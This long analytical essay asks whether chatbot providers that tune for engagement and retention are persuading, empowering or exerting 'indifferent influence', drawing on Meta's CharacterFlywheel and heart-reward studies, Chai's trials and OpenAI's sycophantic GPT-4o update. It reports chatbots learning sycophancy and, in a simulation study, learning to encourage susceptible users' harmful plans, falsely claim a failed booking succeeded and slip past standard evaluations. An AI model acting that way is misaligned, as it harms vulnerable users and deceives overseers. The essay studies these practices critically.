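# Engagement and retention as a chatbot provider's goal: persuasion, empowerment or a third kind of influence

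## Whose goal a chatbot serves, and why usage is a hard case

A chatbot provider is the company that trains, configures or operates a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT. People ask these systems questions they used to type into a search engine. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, write that millions also turn to them as companions and thought partners. Providers have their own goals. Most need revenue, which usually depends on people using the product and coming back to it. A company can pursue this goal without caring what its users believe about vaccines, taxes or themselves. When it tunes a chatbot so that more people return, it might be persuading them, serving them, or doing something that neither word fits. The answer depends largely on how one defines persuasion.

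### Why people want to tell the tools apart

Lukas Finnveden's *Project ideas*, a series of posts on work worth doing before advanced AI arrives, describes how AI could help or harm public reasoning. AI could make careful investigation so easy that society gathers overwhelming evidence on questions where it now has little. People might also come to trust an AI system's honesty more than they can trust most humans', if its developers solve some hard technical problems. But Finnveden also expects AI to become much better than humans at persuasion, partly because it could draw on far more conversations than any person has had. Beliefs might then "depend less on what's true and more on what AI systems' controllers want".

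On this view, the danger is that people's beliefs will follow the wishes of whoever runs the system rather than the facts. People often change their minds in conversation, and nobody should object when they do so because of the facts. Finnveden was forecasting, but Marchal and colleagues already describe current models as highly persuasive, in part because they produce coherent, authoritative-sounding text even when it is wrong.

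The same skills serve both ends, so the tools are hard to tell apart. Finnveden returns to this problem in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He proposes comparing how well an AI system can persuade people of true things with how well it can persuade them of anything at all. A large gap in favour of the truth would be good news. He also notes that it is easier to measure whether people were persuaded than whether they were persuaded of something true, so a developer who trains on the easier measure may well end up with a system that persuades people whether or not its claims are true.

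Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* describes a loop in which people adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption leads more people to trust those tools. An early product could then be hard to replace even if it did not deserve that trust.

### Persuasion and empowerment

AI researchers use the word "persuasion" broadly. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the site of the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, defines it as a model's capability to directly convince users to adopt beliefs or take actions. An everyday example is a chatbot that talks a customer into a more expensive phone contract. The talk treats relationship-seeking as a separate capability, which matters for products whose whole appeal is a relationship. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) also uses the word broadly, because there may be no clear line between rational and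 manipulative persuasion. Someone who argues only from true facts but leaves out all the inconvenient ones is somewhere in between.

A persuader often has a belief target, which is a particular belief that someone has decided, before the conversation starts, the user should end up with. For example, a town council has a belief target if it puts a chatbot on its website to convince residents that a new bus lane is safe. There is no belief target if a chatbot helps a resident compare accident figures for several streets, whatever the figures show.

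Epistemic empowerment is help that leaves a person better able to reach true beliefs by their own judgment. In an example from Marchal and colleagues, a user has some notes for an essay. Instead of offering to write it, the system asks what the user thinks of the structure, if they want that sort of help. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes the capacity at stake as forming, revising and endorsing beliefs for reasons one recognises as one's own. A person can leave the legwork to a machine and keep that capacity, but it weakens when the machine also decides which reasons count and when to reconsider a belief. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) applies the idea to politics, arguing that AI should improve how citizens reason and leave their conclusions to them.

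### The test in its best form

None of these definitions helps much with an actual product. Judging its answers one by one is hard because fair and unfair argument blend into each other. Checking whether users end up with truer beliefs doesn't work for the many questions that have no agreed answer. Forethought gives the example of conceptual work, where it is hard to say what makes a clarification clarifying and not merely satisfying.

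The user-versus-provider test avoids both problems. It classifies an AI system as empowering if the user set the goal it works toward, and as persuasive if the provider did. Applying the test requires finding out what the company built the system to do, which is hard, but it doesn't require knowing the truth about every topic the system discusses.

The test of whose goal a chatbot serves is defensible if it looks at cases where the user's goal and the provider's call for different responses. The system is persuasive if the provider has trained or configured it so that the provider's goal prevails in those cases, and empowering if the user's goal prevails, however much money the provider makes. Having a goal is not enough to make a provider's system persuasive, because every provider has goals, if only to stay in business. A publisher that sells an honest dictionary at a profit has not manipulated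 anyone's beliefs about words. Finnveden's essay for Forethought describes a check that would suit this test, although he proposes it for measuring truthfulness. Evaluators could ask a system pairs of similar questions, one of which touches the developer's commercial interests, and see whether it becomes more evasive or relies on different sources when answering that one.

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) draw the same line for intermediaries in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*. They argue that a lawyer should represent one party and advance that party's interests, whereas the big digital platforms go back and forth between parties, extract value for themselves and largely determine what the parties can do with each other. They want AI agents that act exclusively for the user and run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud. This demands more than the test does,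 since users would control the system itself. Presumably the reason is that a provider that keeps control can change the goal later.

Even in its best form, the test classifies systems by who set the goal, which may not match whether the system does anyone good. If a health service uses a chatbot to convince smokers that smoking causes cancer, the test classifies the chatbot as persuasive because the service has a belief target, even though the belief is true. Conversely, Finnveden worries that some people will ask their AI assistants to shield them from views they find reprehensible, some of which may be correct. Such an assistant passes the test because the user set the goal, even though the user may never learn that he was wrong.

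### Two readings, and the case that divides them

The test does not specify what kind of provider goal is enough. On a narrow reading, the provider must want users to hold a particular belief. On a broad reading, any provider goal that displaces the user's is enough, even if it has nothing to do with belief.

The narrow reading fits Finnveden's sentence about what controllers want people to believe. It also fits much of the research on AI persuasion, which, as Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, describe it, assumed a bad actor who asks a model to persuade. (Their own question is when models would persuade without any such request.)

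*The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest source for the broad reading. It argues that a service cannot be a user's trusted agent while its platform optimises it for engagement, retention and sales. In its example, which does not involve the user's beliefs, a person would gain most from an hour of focused study, but a platform supplies more videos because they bring in advertising revenue. This position paper argues from incentives, and its claim that the two roles can never be combined is stronger than its examples support. Two of its authors work at Huawei, which sells the kind of device their user-controlled agent would run on.

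For many products, the choice of reading makes no difference. Suppose a political party builds a chatbot to convince undecided voters that its candidate will cut crime. A voter who asks it to compare two candidates' records gets answers slanted toward the party's candidate. The party has a belief target, and its goal has displaced the voter's wish for a comparison, so the chatbot is persuasive on either reading. By contrast, suppose a provider charges a flat fee for a research assistant trained for accuracy. An analyst asks for the best evidence for and against a higher minimum wage and gets it. The provider has no belief target and hasn't displaced the analyst's goal, so the assistant is empowering on either reading.

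A companion app is a chatbot that a company markets as a friend, partner or confidant. Its provider will probably track two numbers, engagement and retention. Engagement is how much people use the app in a given period, which can be measured in messages, minutes or reactions. Retention is the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. If a hundred people install the app on a Monday and thirty open it the following Monday, its one-week retention is 30 per cent.

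Suppose a user means to chat for ten minutes before bed. The provider has tuned the app's replies to increase time spent and return visits (some companion apps answer a goodbye with a reason to stay), and she is still typing an hour later. The provider has no opinion it wants her to adopt, so this is not persuasion on the narrow reading. It is persuasion on the broad reading, because the provider's goal prevailed over her plan to stop and sleep.

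Even the broad reading covers fewer cases than it seems to. Many people open a companion app because they want company, and return because they got it. Their return serves both the provider's goal and their own, so neither goal has displaced the other. Applying the broad reading therefore requires knowing what the user wanted, which minutes of use and return visits do not show.

The case is harder because usage and belief are connected through sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user beyond what the facts support. For example, a user describes a plan to put his savings into a friend's restaurant, and the chatbot calls it brave and well thought out without mentioning how he would live if it closed. OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 because of sycophancy. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) attributes the harm to the pattern more than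 to any single reply, which may be defensible on its own. When a user states a medical belief and the chatbot agrees, the agreement works like a second opinion.

Sycophancy can lead people to keep using a system and even to use it more in the short term, but too much of it can tire users and put them off, according to *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025). So a provider that wants usage has some reason to tolerate flattery, within limits. Sycophancy can also affect what users believe. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports theoretical and experimental results in which information chosen in light of a user's hypothesis made the user more confident of it without bringing them closer to the truth. These results concern agreeable answers in general and do not establish that companies train for such answers in order to raise usage.

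If some chatbots flatter users to keep them coming back, their effect on beliefs would differ from that of ordinary propaganda. A campaign chatbot pushes left-wing and right-wing voters toward the same candidate. A chatbot that flattered both would make each surer of what they already thought, and its provider would not care which views they held.

### Intention, and who gains at whose expense

Asking whether anyone meant to affect people's reasoning may not settle the matter. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* uses "bad" for ways AI could unintentionally damage people's ability to work out what is true, and "ugly" for people deliberately using AI to interfere with that ability, for example through propaganda. But it describes the two as a spectrum and says that someone could deliberately exploit the unintended kind of damage.

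Forethought discusses usage under both unintended damage and deliberate interference. Under the first, it lists content that attracts people and monopolises their attention. Under the second, it mentions AI companions, with whom users may spend so much time that persuasion through them could have unusually large effects. It also imagines a company that trains an AI system on something like its own profits without recognising that this could bias what the system tells people. By Forethought's own definitions, that last example looks unintended. It seems meant to show that motivated reasoning can bring a company close to manipulation without any plan to manipulate. That is plausible, but it means that a provider's sincere report of its intentions will not settle how to classify the hard case of usage.

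In their chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling describe alignment (roughly, whether an AI system acts on the right values and interests) as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. They consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of these at another's expense. One of the six such failures they list is an assistant that favours the developer at the user's expense, for instance by manipulating the user to serve the developer's goals. They say commercial objectives may lead developers to build systems that keep users engaged or dependent, and they regard technologies that optimise for engagement at the expense of well-being as existing cases of misalignment.

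This account doesn't require a belief target, so it is closer to the broad reading. But it depends heavily on the word "disproportionately". A developer can profit from a popular assistant without wronging anybody, and Gabriel and Keeling don't explain how to tell when the developer benefits too much, beyond suggesting that fair public deliberation should produce the principles. They consider an assistant aligned with a user when it benefits the user on request and in the way the user expects. An assistant that keeps a lonely person company when asked seems to meet that standard. But they also warn that developers may over-optimise for what users like and produce an appealing product that falls well short of what would be good for them. In that case the provider achieves its goal by pleasing the user, which is a problem for any test that treats serving the provider and pleasing the user as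 opposites.

There are three ways to classify a provider that tunes its chatbot for return visits and does not care what anyone believes. It may be persuading its users to keep using the chatbot. It may be serving them, since they come back for something they like. Or it may be exercising a third kind of influence, called indifferent influence, which a provider chooses for its effect on behaviour, regardless of what beliefs it produces or whether those beliefs are true.

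## How chatbots are trained to be used more

Meta and Chai, which runs a companion app, have published enough about their methods to show how a provider's interest in increasing usage affects what its chatbot writes to users.

### How usage turns into revenue

ChatGPT makes money from subscriptions, advertising and purchases. It has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, the vast majority of them on the free tier, according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on Bloomberg, puts paying subscribers at 100 million, or about one user in twelve.

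These kinds of income reward different amounts of use. ChatGPT's Plus plan costs $20 a month, according to Mediasat's *OpenAI повідомила про понад 100 млн платних користувачів ChatGPT* (2026), and the price is the same whether someone writes every hour or only on Sundays. Every message uses computing power that OpenAI pays for, so the Sunday user may well be more profitable, provided she renews. With subscriptions, OpenAI gains more from retention than from long sessions.

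Advertising rewards a higher volume of use. ChatGPT shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, as CNA's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries* reports, and each extra conversation there is another chance to show one. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put its annualised ad revenue at $1 billion in August 2026. Gupta's *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* reports that the figure had passed $2 billion by late November, out of total annualised revenue of about $50 billion. OpenAI's finance chief also mentioned $3 billion, but she extrapolated that from Cyber Monday alone and warned against overselling it. Heavy use can also lead to purchases, according to Gupta. After OpenAI corrected a billing error, subscribers would reach their usage limits sooner, which could encourage the heaviest users to buy extra credits or a more expensive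 plan.

An advertiser usually wants people to believe something specific, for example that its running shoes are better than a rival's. OpenAI says that the system choosing the ads runs separately from the one writing the answers, and that the choice of ad does not affect the answer. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* notes that this is OpenAI's own description and that nobody independent has confirmed it. Even complete separation would only keep advertisers from influencing the answers. OpenAI would still earn more if people on the free plan talked to ChatGPT more.

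Companion apps can earn money in the same ways, perhaps by charging for a character with a longer memory or showing ads between chats. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report that Character.ai, Chai, Talkie.ai and Replika have attracted millions of users, and complain that the development of such systems remains largely opaque. Chai is a partial exception. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, its researchers Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) call retention the overall metric that commercial companies often try to optimise.

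### From company targets to training rewards

A chatbot company can set a growth target for usage, choose between candidate models by how much people use them, or make usage part of the reward in training.

In December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly active users as the company's main growth metric. This is the revenue the company expects in future, with later income counting for less. In an example quoted by Mint, he said that if the same spending would bring in more weekly users in one region and more expected revenue in another, staff should favour the second region, all else equal. According to 凤凰网, Brockman called weekly users a proxy still one step away from revenue, although an unnamed insider said that OpenAI plans to keep increasing their number.

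A target like this can shape a chatbot through the employees who decide which experiments to fund and which versions to release, even if it appears nowhere in the model's training. If a company judges a product manager by weekly users, she may release a more flattering chatbot without being told to, just by choosing the version that more people came back to. Under a revenue target, she would presumably worry less about free users who ignore the ads and more about subscribers thinking of cancelling.

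Companies usually compare versions of a chatbot with an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to different versions and compares their behaviour. *Blending Is All You Need* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a thirty-day A/B test on Chai's app. One version took each reply from one of three fairly small models, chosen at random, and another used OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5. The mixture did better on both engagement and retention, using a fraction of the computing power. Lu and colleagues conclude that users found it more engaging, entertaining and useful, but their measurements support only the claim that it was more engaging.

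Choosing between models in this way can push a chatbot toward higher usage even if the training itself has nothing to do with usage. For example, a company could train five versions for accuracy alone that happen to differ in warmth. If it releases the one that users return to most, builds the next five from it, and repeats this every month, after a year the chatbot will probably have whatever manner brings people back.

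The most direct way to train a chatbot to be used more is to reward it for usage. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's replies and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. If the score depends on usage, the model learns to write whatever raises usage, including things its developers never thought of.

### How Meta climbed toward engagement

Meta lets people create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie and colleagues describe how the company developed the model behind these characters through fifteen versions, starting from Llama 3.1, one of its general language models. Their stated goal was to improve the breadth and depth of engagement.

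Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engages at all. For example, if one of two users chats on six days of a week and the other on one, breadth measured by day is (6/7 + 1/7) / 2, or 0.5. Depth is the average total engagement among users who engaged at least once. The published definition doesn't specify a unit for depth, which could be messages or minutes.

Neither number can serve directly as a training score. Developers train a language model by calculating how a tiny change to each of its billions of internal numbers would change the score, then adjusting them all slightly in the direction that improves it. This requires a formula connecting the internal numbers to the score. No such formula exists for whether someone opens Instagram on a given day, so engagement is not differentiable. Meta instead trained reward models, which are separate models that predict how well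 a reply will do, and used their predictions in place of engagement.

Each round began with conversations from the version then in use. Meta filtered them for privacy and safety, removed near-duplicates, and limited each character to 3 per cent of the sample so that a few popular ones would not dominate. Trained annotators then read a conversation and chose the more engaging of two possible replies. They also marked needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote some of the bad replies.

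Meta trained its main reward model on these choices with a method that goes back to a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Let *x* be the conversation so far together with the character's instructions, *y*₁ the reply that the annotator chose and *y*₂ the reply that the annotator rejected. The reward model gives each reply a score *r*, and training reduces the following loss:

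$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a probability. Suppose the reward model gives the chosen reply a 2 and the rejected one a 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1), or about 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the probability would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31, and training would correct the model more strongly. After many thousands of comparisons, the score predicts which replies annotators find engaging.

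Meta also trained models on what users did. One predicted p(continue), the probability that the user would continue the conversation within ten minutes of receiving a reply. Others predicted heart reactions, thumbs up, thumbs down and written feedback. Meta kept only p(continue) and thumbs up, and used them only to select training data. For each prompt, a model wrote several replies. Meta scored them and, if the best score was high enough, added that reply to the examples that the next version would learn to imitate.

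Meta kept these user signals out of the reinforcement-learning reward because they are easy to exploit. Users often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery and good wishes are common, and Nie and colleagues say this reproduced the sycophancy OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. Users also tend to give a thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question. A model trained on these ratings would write long answers when it ought to ask what the user meant.

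The reinforcement learning used the main reward model, which was based on annotators' choices. Meta then checked the result offline and ran a seven-day A/B test, typically with 10% of traffic on the new version and 10% on the current one.

Seven of the eight versions that Meta deployed after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement. The largest gains were 8.8 per cent in breadth and 19.4 per cent in depth. The exception, version 12, left breadth almost unchanged (up 0.05 per cent) and lowered depth by 2.9 per cent. Its replies had a preference rate of 70.7 per cent, far higher than usual, under a reward model Meta had trained on user conversations, but only 43.7 per cent under one based on internal conversations. Version 12 also used many more emojis. Training had pushed it toward replies that scored well but did not keep real people talking. Meta now treats a preference rate above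 65 per cent as a warning.

Meta assigned users at random, so the successful versions very likely raised usage for a week. It is less clear which changes caused the increase. Letting characters make pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7 per cent by itself. Characters also followed their creators' instructions more closely, so someone who asked for a grumpy pirate was more likely to get one. The share of replies that broke these instructions fell from 26.6 per cent in version 2 to 5.8 per cent in version 8. Over the same project, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45 to 60 per cent, but a test that measures engagement can't show whether that was warmth, flattery or some of each.

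CharacterFlywheel shows that it can be hard to find a provider's goal by inspecting its training. An auditor who looked only at the reinforcement-learning reward would find annotators' opinions about which replies are engaging. Meta used data on what users actually did at other points, when it selected examples to imitate and when it decided which version to release.

### When approval, session length and return visits disagree

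In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another team at Meta (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did put a user signal directly into the reward. They used the heart or "love" reaction that people can leave on replies from Meta AI, the company's general assistant. About one reply in a thousand gets one.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they are associated with retention. When the share of replies with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8 per cent higher, after adjustment for factors such as the number of prompts. This is a correlation, and people who already like a product may both leave hearts and come back. It still explains why hearts appeal to a company that wants return visits. Hearts arrive within seconds and are tied to particular replies, so they are quicker to observe than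 return visits, which take days and could have many causes.

The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and then built three versions of the assistant, with weights of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 on predicted hearts. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.1 on hearts received 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with a weight of 0, and the version with a weight of 0.3 received 28 per cent more. Hearts are so rare that these increases amount to about 100 and 280 additional hearts per million replies. Helpfulness scores fell by about 4 and 16 per cent, respectively.

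The version with the highest weight on hearts also began ending conversations for no reason. In one example, a user greets the assistant, which replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent with no weight on hearts to 2.8 per cent with the highest. People often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant chat, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average reply to have one. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

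A reward for p(continue) would have discouraged these farewells, since a user who gets a goodbye is less likely to write again within ten minutes. Training for approval and training for session length can therefore encourage opposite behaviour. The user who meant to chat for ten minutes before bed would probably get to sleep earlier with a chatbot trained for hearts than with one trained to keep her typing. However, the A/B test measured hearts rather than minutes, so it shows that training for approval produced behaviour that ends conversations, but not how much shorter they became.

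Session length and retention can also diverge, as Chai found in a much earlier trial. Irvine and colleagues used GPT-J, a small model by today's standards, fine-tuned on novels because ordinary dialogue data made it bland. For each turn the chatbot drafted four replies, and a reward model trained on users' behaviour, without human annotators, picked the one to send. In their headline results, conversations became up to 70 per cent longer and retention rose by more than 30 per cent.

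In one test they compared reward models that predicted different things, and followed new users for thirty days. The figures are changes relative to having no reward model:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

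The system that predicted whether people would continue lengthened conversations most but improved retention least. The one that predicted whether they would accept the reply hardly lengthened conversations, yet it brought back about twice as many additional users. Irvine and colleagues write in their summary that the 70 per cent gain in length "translates to" the gain in retention, but this table does not support that, because the system with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8 per cent. They also found that delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by about 3 per cent, so usage depends partly on things unrelated to the content of the replies.

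The exact numbers may not carry over to current models, which are far more capable. But Meta's more recent work also suggests that "usage" covers several goals, and that a chatbot's behaviour depends on which one its provider picked. A provider that pursues retention could have more reason to let a tired user end the conversation than one that sells ads by the message.

### Learning which users to flatter

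A chatbot can treat some people very differently from others without this showing in average figures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained a small Llama model on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users, played by a second language model that also rated the replies. They kept the conversations with the best and worst ratings, trained the model on them, and repeated the process with the new model.

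In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs again. The chatbot had safety training and almost always behaved well at first, but when every user rewarded encouragement, it learned within a few rounds to encourage them. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea anyway.

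Williams and colleagues then made only a minority of the therapy users susceptible, giving them background information which suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The other users' background suggested that they made their own decisions. Even when just 2 per cent were susceptible, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. At that rate, an inspector who read fifty randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a susceptible user, and would then miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also often failed to flag the trained models.

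The team tried mixing ordinary safety training into the process, which improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations before training worked somewhat better, but in some settings the chatbot learned subtler manipulation instead.

The users in this experiment were simulated, and the researchers decided in advance how susceptible users would respond. The experiment shows that a model can learn to single out such people if they exist and reward it, but not how many real users resemble them or whether any company's chatbot has learned this. The reward was also a rating, which, as Meta's hearts showed, may lead to different behaviour than a reward for return visits. Still, Nie and colleagues found that real users' thumbs up favoured flattery, so the evidence for the basic worry doesn't come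 only from simulations.

In a setting about politics, the chatbot inferred each user's opinion from the question and learned to agree with it strongly, however extreme it was. Williams and colleagues had not given it any political position to promote, and it learned to agree only because agreement earned a thumbs up.

### Two users who disagree

A small example with invented numbers shows how this differs from having a belief target. Amira is 90 per cent confident that her town's new bus lane is safe. Ben is only 20 per cent confident. Both ask a chatbot about it, and the chance that each of them writes again within ten minutes depends on the reply:

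| Reply | Amira continues | Ben continues |
|---|---|---|
| The lane is safe | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| The lane is dangerous | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| The evidence for and against | 0.70 | 0.70 |

A system that maximises p(continue), the probability that a user continues, tells Amira that the lane is safe and Ben that it is dangerous, for an average probability of 0.80. Giving both of them the same reply, whichever it was, would lower the average to 0.70.

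Now suppose the town council runs the chatbot and wants residents to believe that the lane is safe. Suppose also that calling the lane safe would raise Amira's confidence to 95 per cent and Ben's to 30, and that calling it dangerous would lower hers to 80 and his to 10. (Experiments would have to test whether chatbots move people this much.) The council's system tells both residents that the lane is safe, even though this makes Ben more likely to leave. Their average confidence rises from 55 to 62.5 per cent, and the gap between them shrinks from 70 points to 65. Under the system that maximises p(continue), Amira ends at 95 per cent and Ben at 10, so their average confidence hardly changes but the gap grows to 85 points.

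The agreement comes entirely from the numbers in the table. If Ben enjoyed an argument, and continued with probability 0.85 when the chatbot contradicted him, the system that maximises p(continue) would tell him that the lane is safe. It would then give both residents the same answer as the council's system, and nobody could tell the two systems apart by reading these conversations. An evaluator would need to ask the same question while posing as many users, who differ in their opinions and in how much they like disagreement, and check whether the answer changes with the user.

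## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Four days later it began withdrawing the update because it had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI published two posts about what went wrong. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation of OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

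### How OpenAI chose the update

OpenAI had not always paid much attention to usage. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this was controversial, and that some colleagues asked why it would matter whether people used ChatGPT. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the update, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

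There were already signs of trouble in March, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked a few senior staff to look into it.

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes, hoping to improve its science, coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They picked the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests and compared them in an A/B test on real users. The most successful version later became known inside the company as HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

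OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two posts, partly supports this. According to the post, the company's A/B tests generally measure thumbs up and down, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and usage patterns. The post reports only one result from the test of this update, which is that the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it.

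OpenAI also had people try out each new model before release, which it called a "vibe check". The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. One member told the Times that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account of this warning is milder. It says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, and some felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Both accounts could be accurate if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding, but they leave different impressions of what the company knew. Vague unease about tone is easier to overrule than a warning that the model flatters people, especially since OpenAI's rules already prohibited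 flattery. Fortune reported that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, said the assistant was there to help users and not to "flatter them or agree with them all the time".

OpenAI says it had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because of its testers' subjective impressions, and that it released the update because the users who tried it had responded well. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought releasing it was the company's biggest mistake.

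### The release and the rollback

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, and Altman said the update had improved intelligence and personality. Many of the most vocal users disliked it immediately. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. Another asked whether he was among the smartest, kindest and most morally correct people ever to live. ChatGPT told him he might be closer to that than he realised, according to Mint's *Inside OpenAI’s decision to kill the AI model*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report.

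These answers were silly, but OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people's mental health, or for anyone who relied on the chatbot emotionally.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. Changing these instructions is quick because it doesn't require retraining the model. On Monday 28 April the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Altman wrote on Tuesday afternoon that all free users were back on the old version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day.

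OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published on 29 April, said this version behaved in a more balanced way. But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included GG. They report that OpenAI did not restore an older version because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The Journal also reported that the model remained sycophantic after the rollback.

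OpenAI removed the worst of the flattery within days, but it did so by returning hundreds of millions of people to an earlier version, GG, which its chief executive had apparently also criticised for flattery. GG remained the default until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

### How training for approval produced flattery

OpenAI trains its chatbots with reinforcement learning, using several rewards at once. These rewards reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. Their relative weights affect how the trained model behaves.

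The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. It also included changes meant to improve the model's memory of earlier conversations and give it fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the model even more agreeable.

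An example with invented numbers shows how changes that look harmless separately can cause harm together. Suppose a user asks about putting his savings into a friend's restaurant. The primary reward is 0.8 for a candid reply and 0.5 for a flattering one. The reward based on user feedback is 0.4 for the candid reply and 0.9 for the flattering one. The model learns to prefer the reply with the higher weighted average. Before the update, user feedback has a weight of 0.2 and the primary reward has the remaining 0.8. Engineers are considering two changes, each of which would raise the weight on feedback by 0.1.

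| Changes made | Weight on user feedback | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Either one | 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The candid reply wins if the engineers make either change alone. If they make both, the flattering reply wins, although nobody has decided to reward flattery. Testing each change separately would not reveal the problem.

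The real update was more complicated than this. For example, OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Neither of its posts gives the weights it used, and it has not published any experiment that removed one change at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation, that OpenAI's teams found they had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. This is consistent with the company's account but leaves out the other changes.

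It is also unclear how much of the reliance on user approval was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using thumbs up and down in this way for the first time, since it had been collecting them for years. But in its shorter post, OpenAI describes such feedback as a normal part of how it teaches its models. The Journal also reported that earlier training of GPT-4o had relied on users' choices between pairs of slightly different answers. Employees called this method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization", according to extracts from a Journal article that the blogger ziyunli copied in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*. Perhaps the April update was the first to use thumbs as a direct reward, and OpenAI had previously used them in some other way, such as to choose training examples, but neither of its posts makes this clear.

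According to the same extracts, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained heavily on user signals did not do much better on the company's internal tests of science or reasoning, although people liked them more. Some employees had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers continued to use them in later updates because GPT-4o was so successful with users.

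### What OpenAI was trying to achieve

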